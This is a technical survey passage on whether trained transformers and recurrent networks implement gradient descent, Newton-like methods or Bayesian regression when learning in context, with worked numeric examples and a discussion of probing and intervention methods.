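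If a network's predictions depend on the order of the examples, it isn't using a batch gradient step, least squares or exact Bayesian inference about a fixed function. If order makes no difference, the network isn't taking online gradient steps at a fixed rate, unless the inputs are orthogonal. It could still be processing examples one at a time, since recursive least squares does this and gives the same predictions in any order. Order dependence alone is weak evidence for online gradient descent, because any state that decays over time also favours recent examples.

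In decoding, a researcher trains a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity such as Σyᵢxᵢ from the network's state. Success rules out procedures that discard this quantity, but it can't separate batch gradient steps, least squares and Bayesian regression, because they all use it. A flexible probe may also do the computation itself, which is why Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained LSTMs mapped well onto Bayesian states. A careful test on shifted data can therefore be better evidence than a successful probe.

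If a trained network's parameters match those of a network constructed to implement gradient descent, the match can rule out every procedure that computes a different function. Zucchet and colleagues tested for a match by comparing polynomial coefficients, and Tian and colleagues by comparing GRIL's trained weights with the constructed ones. This method only works for very simple networks, and a mismatch in the weights proves little because many weight settings compute the same function.

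Interventions provide the strongest evidence because they test whether the network uses what it stores. Suppose a network seems to hold w in its state, and an experimenter raises w by 0.5 before the pair (2, 3) arrives. If the network only adds up products, the full 0.5 remains. An online gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 corrects part of the change, leaving 0.3. Recursive least squares, with the same assumptions as the Bayesian estimate, leaves about 0.17. If the network doesn't use the stored number, its predictions don't change. A fixed decay factor of 0.6 would also leave 0.3, but it would leave the same amount for every input, whereas the online step would leave 0.45 if the input were 1.

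### Which algorithm trained transformers resemble

Most of the early debate concerned transformers. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear functions with eight inputs and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. They also compared implicit weights, the weights of the linear predictor that best reproduces a network's answers to many queries.

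The best model, which had 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares on noise-free data for almost any number of examples. One step of batch gradient descent, one pass of online gradient descent and nearest-neighbour methods all matched the model less closely.

With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and the transformer used the one with the smallest weights. For a single example with inputs (1, 2) and target 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit, and (1, 2) is the smallest solution. Gradient descent from zero would also end at (1, 2), because every step adds a multiple of the input. The result therefore excludes a single gradient step, but not gradient descent that runs until it converges.

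When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, the transformer behaved like ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty. The algorithm that fit best also changed with depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was still poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

The team then trained probes on models for four inputs. The probes could read the sum Σyᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order a solver would need. As a control, the team trained another transformer on a task where the weights were the same in every sequence, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes did much worse on that model, so the original probes probably did not compute the quantities themselves. But a long run of gradient descent would also produce the two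 quantities in that order.

### Progress from layer to layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, distinguished methods that reach the same solution by how fast they converge. They trained a 12-layer transformer on functions with 20 inputs, then fitted a new readout to each layer to follow how the prediction improved through the network.

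Their main rival to gradient descent was the iterative Newton method, which gradually approximates the inverse of S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

The predictor is then w = MₖΣyᵢxᵢ. For the two pairs, S is 5 and Σyᵢxᵢ is 8. If M starts at 0.1, w starts at 0.8, where the first gradient step at a rate of 0.1 also ends. From there the two methods separate:

| Further steps | Newton | Gradient descent |
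|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.400 |
| 3 | 1.594 | 1.500 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining distance to 1.6, while each Newton step squares the fraction of the distance that remains. In this example, k further Newton steps reach the same point as 2ᵏ − 1 further gradient steps.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

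Fu and colleagues also tried inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton steps. The directions changed with every sequence, so the network couldn't have corrected for them by multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. This is good evidence against the idea that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

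The layer-by-layer comparison doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also progressed at the same rate as the transformer, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method of this type. They mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's method. So whether the transformer's algorithm counts as gradient descent depends partly on how the term is defined. The comparison also relies on readouts that aren't part of the network, so the network may not use the intermediate predictions to produce its final answer.

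### Transformers trained to predict the next item

All these transformers trained on rows of examples, which practically forces a model to learn regression. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, wanted to know whether the same mechanism appears in models that only predict the next item of a sequence. They generated sequences from simulated physical systems. In the simplest, each item s is a fixed matrix times the previous one, and the model has to infer the matrix. The team's hypothesis was that the model fits its own matrix Φ by using gradients to reduce

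½Σ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

This is in-context regression again, with each item as an input and its successor as the target.

The hypothesis implies that an early layer must bring neighbouring items together. In trained transformers with seven softmax layers, a linear probe at position 50 could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but it did much worse on earlier items. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, the first layer retained about four earlier items. These findings confirm a prediction of the gradient account but don't exclude least squares or Bayesian inference, which also need each item next to its successor.

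The multi-layer construction that von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues propose also differs from plain gradient descent. Most of its layers transform the data to correct for curvature, after which a single gradient step gives nearly the regularised least-squares solution.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict the next item learns to take a plain gradient step if the data meet a certain condition. Without that condition, even this simple model generally learns something else.

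### The claim about GPT

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues argued that GPT models, trained on ordinary text, learn from the examples in their input by implicit gradient descent.

Their argument starts from a correct identity. If a gradient step changes a linear layer from W₀ to W₀ + Σeᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is an error signal times the learning rate, its output for a query q becomes

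W₀q + Σeᵢ(xᵢᵀq)

The sum is linear attention with error signals as the values. Dai and colleagues applied this identity in reverse by dropping the softmax from GPT's attention and interpreting whatever values it contained as error signals.

The reverse reading, that attention performs gradient descent, is far weaker because nothing ties the values to a task. With keys of 1 and 2 and arbitrary values of 5 and −1, attention in effect adds 5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 3 to a weight. We can call 5 and −1 error signals, but no prediction error produced them, and by this standard even an attention layer with random weights performs gradient descent.

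Dai and colleagues also compared models that read examples with models that had trained on them, and reported similar behavior. But the training took a single gradient step and changed only some of the attention weights, so it resembled the proposed mechanism from the start. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined this kind of evidence in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found that untrained models, which can't learn from examples, had similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones.

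They also pointed out that in gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on errors passed back through all the later layers, whereas in a forward pass the early layer is computed before the later ones. Shen and colleagues added that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples.

The tasks also differ from regression, where the examples contain all the information about the function. In these tasks, the examples in a prompt may mainly show what kind of answer to give, as with GPT-3 on trivia questions.

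These objections have partial replies. Deutch and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent in which each layer uses only information from lower layers matched in-context learning better than ordinary gradient descent did. Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out batch gradient descent, but not online gradient descent, which also depends on order. These replies leave the hypothesis possible but are not positive evidence for it. A comparison would support it only if gradient descent matched in-context learning better than rival algorithms did, and if the match was closer than in untrained models.

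### Rewriting examples as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a more general identity, which applies to recurrent layers as well as attention. Suppose a layer passes its output to a weight matrix W. Let a be that output for a query without examples, and a′ the output for the same query with examples. Now change W by

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the changed network without the examples gives the same answer as the original network with them. ΔW is the smallest change that does this.

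Suppose W, a and a′ are single numbers, with W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 4. The original network computes 2 × 4 = 8 from the examples and the query. The formula gives ΔW = 6, so the changed network computes 8 × 1 = 8 from the query alone. This works whenever a isn't zero, because some weight always turns a nonzero a into the required output. Dherin and colleagues also checked the identity in a trained ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. This agreement confirms the algebra, which also holds for untrained networks.

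The equivalent weights change as the network reads more examples, and Dherin and colleagues rewrite each change as a gradient step on its own loss. They acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. If a weight goes from 3 to 7 and then to −2, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −4w and the second is a gradient step on the loss 9w, both at a learning rate of 1. Neither loss has a minimum or measures a prediction error. By contrast, the theorem of Shoji and colleagues requires some loss to fall.

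An identity that every network satisfies can't be evidence for gradient descent, because no observation could contradict it. But it expresses the effect of examples as a change in weights, which researchers can use to look for differences between algorithms. Gradient descent would produce a single weight change that works for every query, whereas the change given by the identity generally depends on the query. If another query has a = 2 and a′ = 3, the equivalent weight is 3 instead of 8. For a one-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues could approximate the separate changes with a single one, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries. Least squares and Bayesian regression also produce one predictor for all queries, so this result is compatible with them too.

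Their comparison with explicit gradient descent is more informative. On regression tasks, the equivalent weight changes were similar in direction to those from gradient descent on the same examples, and the test loss fell in a similar way. But the comparison did not include another algorithm, such as least squares, which would also lower the loss.

Dherin and colleagues then replaced attention with a recurrent layer of comparable size. The weight changes, which shrank with attention as examples accumulated, remained unstable with the recurrent layer. The team sees this as an explanation for the weaker in-context learning of recurrent networks. The instability is compatible with online gradient descent, whose steps also fail to settle when the learning rate is too high.

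### An LSTM that favours recent examples

Fu and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between a recurrent network and several algorithms. They trained a 10-layer LSTM on the same regression task as their transformer. For each network and algorithm, they listed the prediction errors at every position in a sequence and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match:

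| Algorithm | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Newton | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Batch gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The LSTM was closest to online gradient descent. But the scores exaggerate the similarity, because all methods make similar errors early on, when there is too little data to identify the function.

A memory test supports the same conclusion. After the networks had read a full sequence, Fu and colleagues tested them on examples from earlier in it. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples, as online gradient descent is. Their version of online gradient descent sets the learning rate so that each step fits the current example perfectly. On the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), it moves w to 2 and then to 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 on the first pair and none on the second. Five steps of Newton's method reached about the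 same overall error as the LSTM, but were no more accurate on recent examples than on older ones.

This excludes exact least squares and exact Bayesian regression, which weight old and new examples equally when the function is fixed. It doesn't exclude a running sum that fades, like the one Jiang and colleagues derived for Mamba. An example that the network already predicts perfectly would separate the fading sum from gradient descent, because only the fading sum would change.

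Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM works online because its memory is limited, but its parameter count casts some doubt on this. If its ten layers were equally wide, its 5.3 million weights would give each layer about 256 units, and recursive least squares for 20 inputs needs only 230 stored numbers. It is at least as plausible that the better procedure is hard to find through training. A readout from the first layer also predicted as well as one from the tenth, so the LSTM made no use of its depth.

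### Equal losses on sequence data

Two 2024 studies, one by Grazzi and colleagues and one by Park and colleagues, extended in-context learning tests to Mamba. Tong and colleagues cite both as evidence that such models can learn in context on synthetic tasks. Park and colleagues found Mamba comparable to transformers on standard regression but weaker on tasks that require retrieval. Grazzi and colleagues reported that Mamba, unlike the LSTM in Fu's experiment, seems to improve its internal representations step by step, as an iterative solver would. Neither finding identifies which solver Mamba might be using.

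In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) obtained an even closer match with a GRU. Each of their artificial texts repeatedly mentions either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, never both, among filler words. A model can therefore predict the name after every "Mr." except the first. The researchers trained a small transformer and a GRU with two layers of 16 units for 1,000 steps on texts of 100 tokens.

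The two models ended with nearly the same loss at every position, and both improved suddenly during training. In transformers, researchers associate such sudden improvement with induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Riechers and colleagues say that a GRU can't form these circuits, so it must solve the task differently, and they leave its mechanism to future work.

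Their theory predicts this match. The lowest possible loss at each position depends only on the data, so any two models that come close to it will have nearly the same loss curve. Matching curves therefore show that both models learned well, but not how they learned. This task also requires very little learning, because a single stored bit can record which name has appeared.

### Fitting a function and finding an example

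The difference between regression and retrieval matters here because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. In regression, the query is usually new and the network has to combine the examples into a predictor, whereas in retrieval the network has to find an answer that is already in the sequence.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) combines both tasks in one problem. In the basic version, the network reads inputs and targets from a linear function and predicts the target for a new input. In a harder version, it receives only a key and must find the input that last appeared with that key, then apply its predictor to that input.

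Some confusion between examples harms retrieval more than it harms fitting. In fitting, if the network multiplies a target by an unrelated input, the product is random and tends to average out over a long sequence. In retrieval, the prediction is wrong whenever the network picks the wrong input.

To fit the examples, a Bayesian learner multiplies Σxᵢyᵢ by a matrix that changes with the data. One-layer linear attention and one-layer recurrent models with fixed decay can't compute this matrix. They can only weight each product xᵢyᵢ by its age, which amounts to a weighted gradient step at a fixed rate. Arda and colleagues measured regret, the total extra loss over the sequence compared with the Bayesian learner. Over long sequences, the best recurrent layer has the lowest regret possible with weights that depend only on age, and linear attention has at least 15% more, even with the best window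 length.

Forgetting helps even when the function never changes, because these layers can't adjust their learning rate as they read. A rate suited to the sum of 1,000 examples makes the predictions far too small after ten. With decay, the sum soon stops growing, so one rate works for most of the sequence. The earlier proof that equal weights are best for H3 applied to a prediction after a fixed number of examples, where this problem doesn't arise.

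Arda and colleagues then trained single-layer versions of a standard transformer and Mamba-2 on two tasks in which the models had to estimate one hidden quantity. The best estimate weights all past observations equally in the first task and gives recent ones more weight in the second. The team worked out from the models' predictions how much each observation counted. In both tasks, the transformer tended to weight observations more evenly, while Mamba-2 tended to give older ones less weight. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret on the first task, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the second.

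Starting training from weights biased towards the opposite preference removed most of these differences. Both architectures can therefore represent either solution, but ordinary training leads them to different ones. The experiment shows how the models weight their observations, but a plain fading sum would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether the models correct errors.

On retrieval, the advantage shifted to the transformer. As the number of keys grew from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed to perform well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. In theory, softmax attention needs a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys, while a recurrent layer needs a width roughly proportional to the number of keys because it must store all the candidates separately.

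A third test examined how models pair inputs with their targets. When each target arrived 16 steps after its input, one-layer Mamba-2 models performed about as well as if they had ignored the sequence, until their short convolution covered 17 items. GRIL's three-token window solves a smaller version of the same problem.

Tong and colleagues also tested retrieval, using models that read up to 512 keys, each with a value of eight tokens. The values usually followed a permanent dictionary, but every token had a 10% chance of being altered, so a model that had memorised the dictionary would get 43% of the values right. One that retrieved them from the sequence could reach 100%. When the questions concerned the oldest 10% of the pairs, models that began training with weak decay learned to retrieve the values, while those that began with strong decay never exceeded 43%.

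On longer sequences, strong decay did better as long as the relevant pairs came last. Tong and colleagues' theory explains why. For random keys with d entries and no decay, the chance of choosing wrongly between two answers is approximately Φ(−√(d/n)), where n is the number of other pairs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 100, this is about 16% for 100 other pairs and 46% for 10,000. More examples therefore make retrieval harder, whereas they normally improve the fit in regression. A simple way to tell which ability a task measures is to add examples and see whether the error rises or falls.

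### Interventions on trained recurrent models

Tong and colleagues also rescaled the decay rates of a Mamba, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They then trained it further to call software tools. In each test, the model read a user's request and a list of tools, usually with the most relevant one first, and had to call the right one. Models with weaker decay chose correctly somewhat more often and invented fewer tools that weren't on the list.

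This experiment shows that decay affects how well a pretrained recurrent model uses its input. It doesn't test for an inner gradient step, because finding a tool in a list is a retrieval task. The model was also trained further after its weights were changed, so part of the effect may come from that training.

The earlier interventions on MesaNet and LaCT targeted inner optimisers that designers had built in, so they can't show whether an ordinary recurrent model has learned one through training.

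To test an ordinary model, an experimenter would have to change its state during a forward pass, with all weights frozen. Regression examples written as text would be a good starting point, because the inputs and targets are known. The experimenter would first look for a direction in the state that changes the slope of the model's predictions for many queries. A direction that affects only one stored example would suggest retrieval.

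The experimenter would next shift the state along that direction, let the model read one more example, and measure how much of the shift remains. Under an online gradient step, less should remain after a larger input, while simple decay would remove the same fraction every time. Shifts of equal size in random directions would serve as a control. This test is difficult in language models because their decay rates may depend on the current token, including the size of the number it represents. The experimenter would therefore also need to vary the input's direction. With two inputs per example, an online step should erase the part of the shift parallel to the new input and leave the perpendicular part intact.
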